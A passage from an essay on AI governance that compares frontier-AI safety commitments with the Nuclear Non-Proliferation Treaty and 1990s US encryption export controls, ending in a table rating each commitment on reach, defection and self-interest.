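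These cases didn't destroy the treaty, because one state's bomb doesn't give every other state a bomb. The closest parallel to publishing a model's weights was the network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, which sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Even with his designs, the buyers needed uranium, factories and years of work. Most members also had reasons to keep their promise. They got help with civilian nuclear power and gained from their neighbours' restraint, and some had an ally's nuclear protection, so it's hard to say how much of the result was due to the treaty itself.

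Kapoor and Narayanan argue on the Knight First Amendment Institute's website that controls on AI capabilities would need constant revision as models became cheaper and new technologies raised similar problems, whereas governments did not have to rebuild the nuclear regime every few years.

The American export controls on encryption in the 1990s failed much faster. Encryption turns a message into a code that only someone with the right key can read, and a longer key is harder to guess. US companies could generally export only products with short keys, often of 40 bits, which allow about a trillion possible values. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with a network of about 250 computers.

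The limit on encryption keys had the same defect as a fixed compute threshold: it weakened as the price of computing fell. Students could eventually read messages that only a government could once have read. The rule also didn't bind programmers in other countries, who could write strong encryption from published mathematics. Opponents printed the code for one encryption method on T-shirts to show how hard it was to control. American software companies lost foreign sales, which gave them a strong reason to fight the rule. The government largely abandoned it by 2000.

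The early export controls left a security flaw that remained fifteen years after the controls stopped serving any purpose. In 2015, researchers found that many websites and browsers still supported the old export-grade keys, and that attackers could trick them into using one.

Both cases fit the four tests, though two cases can't prove a general law. Frontier training resembles the nuclear case as long as it needs large quantities of chips that few factories can make. A published model resembles encryption, because one upload makes it available everywhere. A government could therefore have a realistic chance of limiting who builds the next frontier model, but almost no chance of recalling one that has already been published.

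### The commitments compared

The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above. For laws and physical measures, they assume competent enforcement.

| Commitment | Does it reach newcomers? | Target | Does it survive one defector? | Does it remain in each party's interest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No | Fixed capabilities in its own models | Partly; rivals' conduct can change it | Less so if the company falls behind |
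| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | No | Fixed capabilities in its own models | Partly; OpenAI may relax its safeguards | Less so if rivals drop theirs |
| Voluntary embedded evaluators | No | Frontier | Yes, at the companies that keep them | Probably, while the cost is low |
| White House accord | Only if they sign | Frontier | Yes on paper, but without penalties | Probably, because it demands little |
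| Legal duties above a fixed compute threshold | Yes, if they exceed it and the law can reach them | Frontier | Yes for reporting, no for containing a capability | Only if penalties are credible |
| Repaired software | Yes | Fixed capability | Yes | Yes for owners, though volunteers may lack time |
| DNA screening | Yes, whichever model they use | Fixed capability | No, if another supplier skips the checks | Only with a duty on all suppliers |
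| Concentrated chip production | Yes, until they can make their own chips | Frontier | Only if the defector isn't a major manufacturer | Doubtful for sellers and for China |
| Trained public evaluators | Yes, once a model is available | Both | Yes | Yes for governments |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Only if they join | Fixed capability | Yes, so far | Yes for most members |
| Encryption export controls | No | Fixed capability | No | No |
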